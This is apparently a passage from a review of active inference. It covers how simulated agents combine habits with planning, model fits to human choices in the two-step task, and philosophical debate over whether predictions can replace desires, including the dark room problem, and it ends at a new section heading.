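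The agent obtains the prior in one pass through a network. To find the posterior, it searches for an intention whose predicted future matches the goal image, with a penalty for moving far from the prior. It then averages the two, weighting each by its precision. Suppose the habitual prior is −1 (left) and the goal-directed posterior is +1 (right). If their precisions are 0.25 and 1, the average is (−0.25 + 1)/1.25 = 0.6, and the agent goes right. If training raises the prior's precision to 4, the average becomes (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6, and the agent goes left.

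Han and colleagues tested this in a T-shaped maze that the agent saw through a simulated camera. After exploring at random, the agent could earn a reward of 1,000 for reaching the left exit or 500 for the right. As it repeated the task, the habit's precision rose faster than that of the goal-directed intention, so the habit gained more weight. The agent stopped searching once the weighted average of the two was precise enough, and therefore needed fewer rounds of planning over time. Its goal-directed behavior became quick and habitual without a separate mechanism for handing over control.

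They then removed the reward on the left and gave the agents an image of the right exit as their goal. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training mostly changed direction within the first two trials. Those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps were more likely to keep going left, as overtrained animals do. The overtrained agents were also slower to relearn over a longer period, and habit was only part of the reason. As their habits became uncertain, they relied more on the goal-directed system, but that system also needed time to adjust, possibly because training keeps it close to the habits.

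The rule for when to stop planning has a weakness, because averaging two intentions always gives a more precise result than either alone, even if they conflict. In the example, the habit and the goal point in opposite directions, and the average still has a precision of 5. Han and colleagues reply that minimising the divergence between the two intentions makes both less precise when they conflict. But the habit comes from a single pass through a trained network, so only further training can make it less precise. Overtrained agents still followed the old habit at first.

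The agent could also pursue goals it had not trained on, such as reaching the middle of the maze or seeing as much red as possible. In an earlier version of the model, described in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023), agents achieved such goals in 97% to 100% of trials. For the colour goals, the agents only had to choose between two exits that they already used by habit. Habits help the agent plan by narrowing its search, but the narrower search can leave out the solution. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the agent may be unable to reach places that its habits do not cover.

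### From food to water

The rat was hungry throughout training and is now thirsty, so its goal has changed, but the lever and chain still work as before. Water now has a reward of 0 and food a reward of −3, so the correct probability of choosing the lever falls from 0.95 to 0.05.

| Agent | Lever when hungry | Lever on first becoming thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Trained policy, goal not an input | 0.95 | 0.95 |
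| Trained policy, goal an input | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid, three rounds of refinement | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid that skips planning when certain | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Planner with habit prior after 50 presses | 0.999 | 0.72 |

The planner adapts at once because its model of the box is still correct. It only has to repeat the calculation with the new rewards. The trained policy without a goal input keeps giving the lever a probability of 0.95, even when the rat is thirsty, until it is retrained. If each round of retraining covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the right log-odds, the rat starts to favour the chain after seven rounds.

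The hybrid's first guess is wrong, but it corrects most of the error within three rounds. If it skips planning whenever the network's certainty is high, it makes the same mistake as the trained policy, because that certainty comes from training on the old goal and doesn't fall when the goal changes. Tschantz and colleagues expect the balance between their two processes to adjust when circumstances change, but they cite only preliminary experiments.

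Saved policies have a similar problem. Maisto and colleagues state that their method works only while preferences stay fixed. Their rat notices that a habit has gone wrong when a reward fails to appear. The thirsty rat still gets food from the lever, as expected, so it would plan again only if it treated thirst itself as a change of context.

A policy can also take the goal as an input. If the rat trained while hungry on some days and thirsty on others, and the network received that state as an input, the network can select the lever when the rat is hungry and the chain when it is thirsty. The rat then switches at once without planning. Fast adaptation to a change of goal therefore does not prove that an animal or a machine plans, because it may have trained on that goal before.

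To tell the two kinds of control apart, an experimenter could swap what the lever and the chain deliver and let the rat see the result once. A rat that plans with a model and updates it can use what it saw immediately, while a hungry rat following its trained policy will go back to the lever until further training changes that policy.

Han and colleagues point out two other limits of a policy that takes its goal as an input. It normally needs training on the goals themselves, and the designer has to be able to express the goal as an input. For example, an agent that should see more red could receive an entirely red picture as its goal, but no place in the maze looks like that. A planner can handle this goal easily by scoring each predicted image according to how red it is.

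### What habit and planning have in common

"Unify" could mean that habit and planning have the same objective, use the same algorithm or store the same information. The case for a shared objective is good, with some qualifications. Tschantz and colleagues use the same bound to train the network and run the planner, although the network maximises its average over the data and the planner maximises it for the current state. But they designed the agent that way, so its behaviour is not evidence that habits and planning in animals share an objective. In the other accounts, habit and planning have less in common. Table E holds counts of past choices, and Han and colleagues train their agent on the sum of a free energy and a separate reinforcement learning loss. The model-averaging account uses one score for all models, but a simple model may leave out the goal that a detailed one includes.

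Model-based control searches at the moment of choice, while model-free control evaluates a learned function, so they differ in speed and in the mistakes they make. The hybrid runs them one after the other. Its success is weak evidence for the theory, because the Go-playing program AlphaGo had already used a trained policy to suggest moves to a planner, for practical reasons. Millidge says it is not yet clear whether AlphaGo's planning method counts as variational inference.

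The two methods differ most in what they store. A rat that has stored only "lever, 0.95" cannot recover what the chain does, because the number would be the same if the chain brought water, sawdust or nothing, provided the reward was −3. A rat can compute the number from a model of the box and a goal, but not the reverse. Likewise, calling the model-free driver's stored values amortised inference explains how they could agree with a planner's, but the driver still doesn't know where the roads lead.

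Trial and error and foresight therefore still differ under the unified account, but not in what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent with foresight has a model it can consult when it has a new goal or new facts. Habits need not come from trial and error, since the hybrid's network learns from imagined outcomes and Maisto and colleagues' rat saves plans it has already made. As long as the goal and the world stay within what the agent trained on, a good habit can give the same answer as planning with much less computation.

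## How well these models describe human choices

The agents so far have been simulations whose designers decided how they plan and form habits, so their behavior doesn't show whether people choose in the same way. Researchers have started to apply active inference to everyday skills, as in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), but much of the evidence about model-free and model-based choice comes from a simple game called the two-step task.

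### The two-step task

In each round, the player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each of which may give a reward. The chance of reward for each of the four options drifts over time, so the player has to keep learning.

The rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of control. Suppose every option has a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2. The player goes left, lands unexpectedly on the blue screen and wins a reward of 1.

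- A model-free player credits the choice that came before the reward. The value of left rises to 0.6 and the value of right stays at 0.5, so the player goes left again.
- A planner raises the value of the blue option to 0.6 and works out which way leads there. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right 0.57, so the planner switches.

If a common transition is followed by a reward, model-free control and planning would both make players repeat their first choice. Model-free control shows up as an effect of outcome, because players repeat a rewarded first choice whatever the transition. Planning shows up as an interaction between outcome and transition, because the effect of a reward depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

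People usually show both patterns. The standard explanation is a hybrid reinforcement learning model, which computes model-free and model-based values separately and takes a weighted average of them. In the example, the average is higher for left unless the model-based values get more than about 71% of the weight. In Tschantz and colleagues' hybrid, planning instead starts from the trained policy's output.

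### Active inference against the hybrid model

Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, fitted the hybrid model and an active inference model to four existing datasets. Players in three of them (Online, Magic Carpet and Spaceship) tried to win rewards. In the fourth, Shock, they tried to avoid electric shocks to themselves or a stranger.

The active inference model plans, scoring the options on each screen by expected free energy. A parameter λ sets the preference distribution. When λ is 0, the agent's choices depend only on information. When λ is 1, the distribution gives reward a probability of 0.88, and near the upper limit of 10, information hardly affects the choices. The model also has a fixed tendency to repeat the previous first choice, which is a simple form of habit prior, but it has no model-free learner.

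Gijsen and colleagues compared the models using AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The table shows the estimated share of people whom active inference describes better than the hybrid.

| Data | People | By AIC | By BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Spaceship | 21 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Online | 197 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 0.50 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.65 |

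For Magic Carpet and Spaceship, the probability that active inference describes more people than the hybrid (the exceedance probability) was above 0.99 on both criteria. For the other data, BIC favoured active inference but AIC did not. Gijsen and colleagues conclude that the extra parameters of the active inference models did not improve the fit enough to justify them. This is puzzling, because BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC does.

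The players also behaved differently. The Magic Carpet and Spaceship data come from *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, in which Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions mostly planned. The more these players planned, the better active inference tended to describe them relative to the hybrid, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.63.

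The Online and Shock players showed a clearer effect of outcome. When Gijsen and colleagues simulated players with the fitted parameters, the hybrid model reproduced this effect and the active inference model did not. The active inference model's tendency to repeat choices cannot produce the effect, because it is equally strong whether or not the last choice paid off. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) draws the same distinction between habits, which psychologists traditionally define as responses that do not depend on their outcome, and model-free learning, which depends on reward. Gijsen and colleagues suggest that a future version of the active inference model could learn its habits from experience.

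The active inference model also values screens oddly, by adding up the scores of both options, while the hybrid's planner counts only the better one. Suppose the options on one screen give a reward 75% and 25% of the time, and both options on another give a reward 55% of the time. Leaving aside the value of information, the active inference model gives the second screen a higher value, although a player who picks the best option would do better on the first. Plain marginal inference leads to the same mistake.

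### Seeking information or learning differently

About half of the players had a low λ, which suggests that they were sensitive to information. The Magic Carpet and Spaceship choices also showed a sign of this. Two or three rounds after a common transition, players tended to switch to the other first choice, whatever the outcome had been. Some said afterwards that they had deliberately visited one screen several times before aiming for the other.

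The hybrid did not reproduce this switching, and active inference reproduced it only weakly, even in simulations of players with a low λ. The link between λ and active inference's advantage was also weaker than the link with planning, with correlations of −0.35 for Magic Carpet and −0.45 for Spaceship. Many of the other players had a λ near the upper limit. For them, the model is in effect a planner that seeks only reward, so curiosity cannot explain why it fits better.

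Another possible explanation is that the models learn differently. The hybrid stores a single number for each option, but the active inference model stores a distribution over that option's chance of reward. An agent that has seen 7 rewards in 10 attempts and one that has seen 70 in 100 would both estimate a chance of 0.7. After one more reward, the first estimate rises to 0.73, while the second barely changes.

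Most of the active inference models also include forgetting. Surprising outcomes weaken what the agent has learned about an option, and its beliefs about options it has not chosen recently drift back to their starting values. The version without this drift did badly on all four data sets. The hybrid had no forgetting, although earlier studies had found that adding it improves fits on this task.

Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the better fit comes from how the model learns or how it chooses. One could test this by giving a planner that seeks only reward the same distributions and forgetting. If that planner fitted just as well, the better fit would be little evidence for expected free energy as an account of how people choose.

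### Adding reaction times

Choices alone give limited information about what a player is doing, so Garrido-Pérez, Lemoine and colleagues (2025) also modelled reaction times in *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task*. They combined Gijsen and colleagues' model with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up to a decision threshold. Evidence builds up faster when the options' expected free energies are further apart, so the combined model predicts quick decisions when one option is clearly better.

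They fitted the combined model to 23 of the 24 Magic Carpet players. It beat a hybrid reinforcement learning model with the same drift-diffusion process on both AIC and BIC, with an exceedance probability of 1. These are the same players as before, so the result is not independent confirmation.

On the second choice, players were faster when the scores were further apart, as predicted. On the first choice, the difference in scores had almost no effect on their speed. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues suggest that players had often made their first choice before the options appeared, because they had more than three seconds between rounds but only two between the first and second choices.

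The second-choice result also counts against a proposed definition of mental effort as the distance between a plan and a habit. With no habit involved, that definition predicts the least effort when two options have similar scores, but players were slowest on these choices.

Adding reaction times made the model's parameters easier to estimate. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues simulated players with known parameters and checked whether fitting the model recovered them. In the fullest version of the model, the correlation between true and recovered values rose from 0.51 to 0.71 for λ and from 0.41 to 0.89 for the learning rate. They still could not tell which kinds of forgetting the players used.

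### Paying for information

The two-step task was not designed to study curiosity. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which players could buy information. Twenty-five people played 120 rounds while the researchers recorded their brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals at the scalp.

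In each round, the player chose between a safe path worth 6 apples and a risky path worth between 0 and 12. The risky path was randomly good or bad in each round. In some rounds, the player could first give a ranger one apple to find out which it was.

Zhang and colleagues compared an active inference model with basic model-free and model-based learners, and the active inference model scored best on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). That model had five adjustable parameters, including separate weights for reward and two kinds of information. The other models had two and three parameters, none of which produced information-seeking.

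Players nearly always asked the ranger when they could, but this does not show that they valued information for its own sake, because a player who knew the odds and wanted only apples would also ask every time. By the odds that Zhang and colleagues give, the risky path was worth 9.6 apples on average in good rounds and 2.4 in bad ones. A player who asks and then picks the better path therefore gets (9.6 + 6)/2 − 1 = 6.8 apples on average, compared with 6 for a player who never asks.

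Taking the risky path in a round known to be bad is better evidence of curiosity, since the player gives up 3.6 apples on average. Players did this early on, while they were still learning the odds. They also did it occasionally near the end, which the active inference model did not capture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players may have forgotten the odds and wanted to check them.

In the EEG data, expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole during the decision about the ranger, and in the middle frontal gyrus during the choice of path. These correlations are hard to interpret, because expected free energy includes reward, which also correlated strongly with brain activity in both decisions. The amount of uncertainty did not correlate significantly with brain activity after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

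The locations also changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk In Human Decision-Making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, February 2024), expected free energy correlated with activity in the lateral occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. The journal eLife judged it useful but incomplete, and asked for a comparison model and a proper examination of alternative explanations. It also judged the August 2024 version incomplete, because of problems with multiple comparisons and a lack of model validation.

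Zhang and colleagues then corrected for multiple comparisons, which again changed some of the regions, and added a round-by-round comparison of the model with the players' choices. One reviewer of the final version still advised caution about the regions. The comparison with the players' choices does not depend on the EEG, but it would be more convincing if one of the rival models had also been able to seek information.

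### Planning that looks model-free

The hybrid model attributes the effect of outcome to a separate model-free learner, but a planner could also produce it. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that people plan whole sequences of actions and carry them out automatically, as they do when tying shoelaces. Suppose a player decides on "left, then top", passes through the blue screen without paying attention to it, and wins. Because a win looks the same on every screen in the original game, the player knows that the sequence won but not which screen it went through, and so goes left again, as a model-free player would.

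Morris and Cushman tested this with 96 people in a version where rewards ranged from −5 to 5 points and the final screen showed which option had produced them, so a player who planned using sequences would know where the reward came from. Players still tended to repeat a rewarded first choice whether the transition had been common or rare, which planning with sequences does not easily explain.

The players also showed signs of using sequences. After a reward, those who repeated their first choice were more likely to press the same second button, and pressed it faster, even when they landed on the other screen.

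In a second experiment, with 197 people, each first choice had a 20% chance of leading to a red screen. Rewards on that screen were therefore irrelevant to planning, but players were still more likely to repeat their first choice after receiving one there. Morris and Cushman conclude that people plan which sequences to use and also choose single actions in a model-free way.

Hare and Feher da Silva suggest in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that people whose choices look model-free may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the game works. This could explain some of the Online and Shock results, because those players did not get detailed explanations of every part of the task. It fits Morris and Cushman's second experiment less well, because they excluded 84 people who said they had not believed key facts about the design.

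### Learning when to plan

If people have two systems, something has to determine how much each one contributes. One proposal is that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn through experience to recognize when planning is worthwhile.

Their game had two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always went to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the rewards on the planets changed gradually. A planner who finds a good reward on the red planet knows which ship to take from either pair. A model-free player learns only about the ship just taken, which helps little when the other pair comes up next.

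Held and colleagues trained 71 students on a version in which the pair usually changed between rounds, and 69 on a version in which it usually stayed the same. Both groups then played an identical test, in which the pair changed in half the rounds. In the fitted hybrid model, the average weight on planning was 0.79 for the first group and 0.67 for the second.

The raw choices did not show the difference that Held and colleagues had predicted, so the evidence for it comes from the fitted model. The group that was used to changes was also less inclined to repeat its choices regardless of reward. Although the result fits the idea that people weigh the effort of planning against its benefits, the experiment did not measure how effortful the students found planning.

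### Testing for a shared objective

In the unified account, habits are stored answers to the problem that planning solves. None of the models fitted to these players includes such a habit. Gijsen and colleagues' model plans and tends to repeat its choices, but this tendency does not come from earlier planning. The model's success with the Magic Carpet and Spaceship players is some evidence that people plan and seek information, but it doesn't show how their habits form.

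The hybrid's two learners work separately, but both learn to obtain reward, so its success with other players is not evidence against a shared objective either. Held and colleagues' result could likewise come from two systems competing for control, or from a single inference process that refines a stored answer only when doing so seems worthwhile.

A more direct test would check whether players who value information come to repeat informative choices, even when those choices brought no reward. They should if habits store the results of planning with expected free energy. An ordinary model-free learner would repeat only the choices that were rewarded.

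The two-step task is poorly suited to such a test, because players learn only about the options they choose, and they mostly choose the ones that yield high rewards. Gijsen and colleagues point to an earlier study that separated reward from information by hiding the outcome in some rounds. It found that people were sensitive to how much they could expect to learn, but it did not test whether this sensitivity affected their habits.

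## The argument that prediction replaces desire

The models that researchers have fitted to the two-step task all contain something that marks reward as worth pursuing, either a stored value or a preference distribution. Some proponents of active inference argue that a complete account of the mind needs no such ingredient. In their view, people act because of what they predict, and a desire is at most a special sort of prediction. The argument goes roughly like this:

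1. Agents act in order to reduce prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory signals the brain predicts and those it gets.
2. Predictions are belief-like states.
3. Predictions and their precision are enough to explain every action.
4. So agents have no desires distinct from their beliefs.

Philosophers usually discuss this argument in connection with predictive processing, a family of theories, including active inference, in which the brain works by predicting its sensory input. The argument best fits older versions of active inference, because newer ones represent preferences separately.

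### How a prediction moves the body

On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the signals it would receive from the muscles and joints if the arm were already up. The arm is still down, so the prediction is wrong. As Junker and colleagues explain, this error triggers reflexes that contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction, so the prediction serves as a motor command.

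The brain could also remove the error by accepting that the arm is down. Whether it does depends on precision. Suppose a rat predicts that its stomach fullness is 10, while the signals from its stomach indicate 2. Its best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision. If the prediction has a precision of 1 and the signals 4, the estimate is (1 × 10 + 4 × 2)/5 = 3.6, and the rat mostly accepts that it is hungry. If the precisions are 99 and 1, the estimate is 9.92. The estimate stays close to the prediction, and the rat can only close the gap between the estimate and the signals by eating.

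A prediction of this second kind is an optimistic prior. Typical examples are predictions of a full stomach, steady blood sugar and a body temperature of about 37°C. The agent also has to expect surroundings in which it can meet these needs, even when it is somewhere cold and barren. Junker and colleagues describe a 2009 simulation in which an agent first experienced the correct sequence of movements without being able to act. Once it could act, it made its observations follow the sequence it had learned to expect.

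### The desert landscape

In 2013, the philosopher Andy Clark described the resulting picture of the mind as a desert landscape, with "neither goals nor reward signals as such". Friston has endorsed this view, at least at times. In a reply to Clark, quoted in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020), he writes that "the landscape of explanations becomes progressively deserted" as the theory absorbs one construct after another.

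Clark resists the conclusion that predictions replace desires, although he agrees that one kind of state plays the role of both belief and desire. He thinks this leaves a richer picture of agency than eliminating desire would. His position is closer to reduction than elimination. Someone who identifies desires with certain predictions can accept that people have desires, just as a chemist who identifies water with H₂O accepts that there is water. Both reduction and elimination conflict with the Humean theory, which holds that desires cannot be reduced to beliefs.

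Friston sometimes presents the claim that prediction replaces desire as a consequence of the free energy principle. But Junker and colleagues point out that if the principle means only that persisting systems behave as if they minimised free energy, it leaves open how they do so. Some systems could do it by having desires.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

If agents act only to reduce prediction error, they should apparently find somewhere dark and quiet and stay there. The mathematician David Mumford remarked in 1992 that perfect prediction would resemble nirvana, a state in which nothing surprises you. He did not mean it as an objection, but *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that it is a serious one. According to *The Problems with Prediction*, this "dark room problem" is a cluster of related concerns, and they need different answers.

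The simplest version of the dark-room problem confuses surprise with how varied an agent's sensations are. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise also depends on the agent's model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a cave is always dark and a meadow shows an animal ten scenes equally often. The entropy of the animal's sensations is 0 in the cave and ln 10, or 2.30, in the meadow. But if the animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each meadow scene 0.099, the surprise at each moment is 4.61 in the cave and only 2.31 in the meadow, so the animal should leave the cave. A cave-dweller whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.9 should stay, and Friston points out that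 such animals exist. For this reason, *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

This reply works only if experience barely changes the model. Suppose the first animal's expectations rest on 100 past moments, of which one was dark. After 900 dark moments in the cave, it would assign darkness a probability of 901/1,000, or about 0.90, and would expect darkness as a cave-dwelling animal does.

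Hunger alone does not solve the dark room problem. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) cites Klein's remark that someone lying in the dark could predict perfectly well that they will get hungrier and then die. The agent therefore has to predict that it will be fed, and keep predicting this while it starves. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that evolution provides such predictions. An animal may go on expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which keeps it looking for food.

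In response, Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room so that it meets every bodily need. They doubt that anyone would stay. A theorist could answer that people also predict seeing friends and going on hikes. Sun and Firestone object that this brings desire back in, because what counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation, where someone else would predict a feast. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* makes a similar objection to the word "optimistic", since it would also apply to an agent that sought out dark rooms.

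This objection is less damaging than it looks. The theorist could drop the word "optimistic" and describe each prediction by its content and precision. If desires are predictions, every desire should have a matching prediction, so finding a match does not count against the theory. The theorist still has to explain where the predictions come from without simply inferring them from what people do, but that problem concerns whether the theory explains behaviour.

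Another reply appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that leaving the room raises prediction error for a while but lowers it in the long run, because the agent learns to predict better. They say the drive to explore arises naturally from minimising expected free energy. But in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, from the same year, Millidge and two of the same co-authors had argued that extending free energy into the future does not by itself produce this drive.

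Sun and Firestone also point to behaviour with little predictive benefit. People replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill person may finally take a long-planned trip. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain details such as poetry reading or rollercoaster rides. The claim that all action reduces prediction error can therefore be defended against the dark room objection, but only by assuming predictions that experience does not revise.

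### When the water is contaminated

Predictions that resist revision are a problem for the premise that predictions are like beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis held that "any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. For example, two rats could have the same beliefs about everything in the box, including what the lever and the chain deliver, even though one wants food and the other wants water.

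Klein builds on this point in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). Junker and colleagues set out the argument using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If ordinary evidence could revise this prediction, a long spell of thirst would count against it, and the agent might stop expecting to drink. So the prediction has to resist evidence to cause action. But when the agent learns that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change, or the agent will poison itself.

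One could add an exception to the prediction, as in "when I am thirsty, I drink water unless it is contaminated". Sun and Firestone reply that people also go without water during a religious fast or a hunger strike, and nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals. If the prediction resists revision, it is unclear how it could acquire such exceptions. A Humean agent avoids this problem because it can change what it wants without changing its beliefs.

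The contaminated water is not the best example of this, though. A Humean could say that the agent still wants to quench its thirst safely and has only changed its mind about whether this water will do that. A predictive agent could similarly keep a general prediction that it will be healthy and hydrated, and work out what it will drink from its beliefs about the water. Sun and Firestone object that a prediction like "I won't die of thirst" is too vague to guide action, but a planner could supply the missing steps.

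Fasting is harder to explain this way, because the agent may know that water would quench its thirst and still not drink. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that a hunger striker's social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than predictions about the body. Such expectations need not be innate, since people can acquire them from parents or peers.

This answer allows goals to change, but it does not make the predictions much like beliefs. The agent needs some predictions that change with the evidence about the water and others that persist despite the evidence about its own body. A Humean assigns the first role to beliefs and the second to desires.

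### Knowing where your hand is

Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that predictions differ in this way, but they describe the direction of fit as a "constant negotiation". In their example, a child sees herself as brilliant at maths. This prediction works as a goal at first, but it becomes more like a belief if she finds that she is not very good and revises it.

But the child could also learn that she is not very good and still want to be. Yon and colleagues argue that a single state cannot represent both how things are and how we want them to be. For someone reaching for a mug, one state would have to represent that the hand is at their side and that it is on the mug. Making the prediction more precise worsens the problem, because the evidence against it then gets less weight. The hungry rat with precisions of 99 and 1 estimates its fullness at 9.92, so the state that is supposed to make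 it look for food also represents it as having just eaten. Klein likewise calls it absurd to suppose that we act by hallucinating the goal and then moving towards it.

In the standard account of movement, the brain deals with this by reducing the precision of signals from the body during movement. Yon and colleagues reply that people can watch their own movements and correct a reach when something disturbs it, which would be difficult if the brain were ignoring evidence about where the hand is.

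A theorist could put the two representations at different levels of the brain's hierarchy, so that one level predicts the hand on the mug while another tracks where the hand is. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels may not distinguish between beliefs and desires. They claim only that at least one level does, and a brain that kept the two representations at different levels would be consistent with that claim.

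They also cite drug addiction, in which people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. This is weaker evidence, because the expectation is about how the drug will feel and the compulsion is about taking it, so a predictive theorist can treat them as two predictions with different contents. The same reply could cover obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

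Predictions that people hope will turn out false are a better test. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much tonight, so they bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. If predictions cause the actions that fulfil them, this one should make the person drink more.

Part of the reply is that only precise predictions of bodily signals lead to action, according to Van de Cruys and colleagues. This explains why someone who expects a stock-market crash does not try to cause one. But drinking is a bodily action, and the person may be very confident that they will drink. Something other than confidence has to explain why they take precautions against drinking, while an equally confident prediction of eating dinner leads them to eat it.

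### How predictions could rank actions

Even if predictions can start an action, an agent still has to choose between actions. Klein objects in *What do predictive coders want?* that predictions alone give the agent no way to rank those actions. Junker and colleagues explain that without values, the agent would need long lists of conditional predictions about what it will do in each situation.

A list of predicted choices grows quickly as options are added. With ten foods, an agent can store one value for each and choose from any menu by picking the food with the highest value. If it instead stores a prediction of its choice for every menu of two or more foods, it needs 1,013 predictions.

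In *Predictive Processing* (Klein, 2020), an unpublished letter, Klein also worries that control by error signals would be too slow. An error that carries little information takes many rounds to correct, just as a parent may have to offer many snacks to a toddler who only says no. This delay is a problem when a lion is approaching. But it results from using error signals for control, and giving the agent desires would not make those signals more informative.

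Clark answers the ranking problem by treating desires as "varying forms and time-scales of prediction", with precision determining how strongly each one motivates. They are counterfactual predictions about what the agent would observe if it acted. In its strongest form, the proposal covers predictions ranging from the agent's whole life to its muscle movements. For example, someone might predict that they will stay fit over the years, go for a run that day, and swing their leg forward in the next second. The slower predictions shape the faster ones, and only the fastest engage the reflexes.

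The agent then does not need a list for every menu, because it can give each option a precision and follow the most precise prediction. Precision can also change with circumstances. Van de Cruys and colleagues suggest that some predictions about the body are precise from birth, while others become precise through repetition, as habits do, or through learning from other people. Agents also become more committed to a goal when they are reducing error faster than expected. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) also start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others, and call this a compelling response to the puzzle about desire.

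On this proposal, beliefs and desires are the same kind of state, differing in precision and in how they connect to action. The proposal explains why one can gradually become the other, as with the child who gives up on being brilliant at maths. It also explains changes in motivation without positing a separate system for assigning value.

### Does precision bring desire back?

The argument depends on what sets the precision of the agent's prediction that it is well fed. Precision is the inverse of uncertainty, so an agent following Bayes' rule should become less confident in this prediction as its stomach empties. But the theory requires the prediction to stay precise as the evidence against it mounts, and if hungrier animals try harder to find food, it may have to become more precise.

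Van de Cruys and colleagues openly describe the agent's initial confidence in good outcomes as "unwarranted". But if a number stays high because an outcome matters to the agent and not because the evidence supports it, the number measures importance rather than degree of belief, even if it is called precision.

A single number also cannot easily represent both how likely an outcome is and how much it matters. Suppose a rat can have a pellet worth 1 for certain, or try for cheese worth 4 with a probability of 0.5. A Humean rat multiplies value by probability and gets 1 for the pellet and 2 for the cheese. A rat that stored only the weights 1 and 2 would make the same choice. But probability and value can vary independently, which is Lewis's point again. If the cheese became harder to get, or if the rat got tired of it, the weight of 2 would have to fall, and the rat could not work out the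 new weight without knowing both how likely the cheese was and how much it mattered.

Junker and colleagues also object that if the agent adjusts precision as it chooses, the theory explains the agent's choices by a smaller agent inside it, whose choices also need explaining. This is the homunculus fallacy, and it brings motivation in "through the back door". An automatic process could avoid the fallacy. For instance, low blood sugar might raise the precision of predictions about food without anyone deciding that it should. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the agent's model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise a prediction, and these could work automatically too.

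An automatic process of this kind would still not be belief-like, because its function would be to make the animal pursue food when it needs food, whatever the evidence about whether it will get any. A Humean can accept that the brain implements desire by adjusting the weights on predictions, so the eliminative argument has to show that the weights follow from belief alone.

### Two equally attractive options

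In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay and gets stuck because it has no reason to prefer either. Junker and colleagues argue that an agent with only precision-weighted predictions would also get stuck if its predictions of eating each bale were equally precise. Some philosophers think that people avoid this by forming an intention, a commitment to one option that is neither a belief nor a desire.

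One reply is that some hidden prior always makes one option slightly more precise. Clark says something similar about a person who watches two overlapping films and decides to attend to one. On this account, the person predicts seeing that film, which raises the expected precision of its signals. Junker and colleagues object that this denies that the options were ever equal, and they make the same objection to the suggestion that random noise in the brain breaks the tie.

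The reply about noise seems stronger than they allow. Noise can affect which option the agent takes without affecting how it rates the options. Under the softmax rule, for example, an agent choosing between two policies with equal scores picks each with probability 0.5. The case also does little to support desire in particular, because a donkey with two equally strong desires has the same problem.

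Junker and colleagues draw a more important lesson from the reply about hidden priors. If an agent's actions always show which of its predictions was most precise, then its strongest desire is by definition the one it acted on, and the agent can never act against that desire. But someone on a diet may want the cake more than anything else on the table and still leave it. To refuse the cake, the predictive agent has to predict stubbornly that it will not eat any. It can also predict that the cake would taste good, but neither prediction amounts to wanting the cake.

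## Whether the preference distribution is a desire under another name

An agent with a separate preference distribution can want the cake and still refuse it. Suppose its preferences make a sweet taste worth 2 nats and keeping to its diet worth 3. Eating the cake then scores 1 nat worse than refusing it, so the agent refuses, but its preference for sweetness is unchanged. Junker and colleagues argue that the preference distribution, C, works as a desire, whatever proponents of active inference call it. They trace this role to 2015, when Friston and others introduced expected free energy. In their view, both sides of the debate about prediction and desire kept assuming that the theory could not accommodate desires.

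### An agent that prefers red in a blue world

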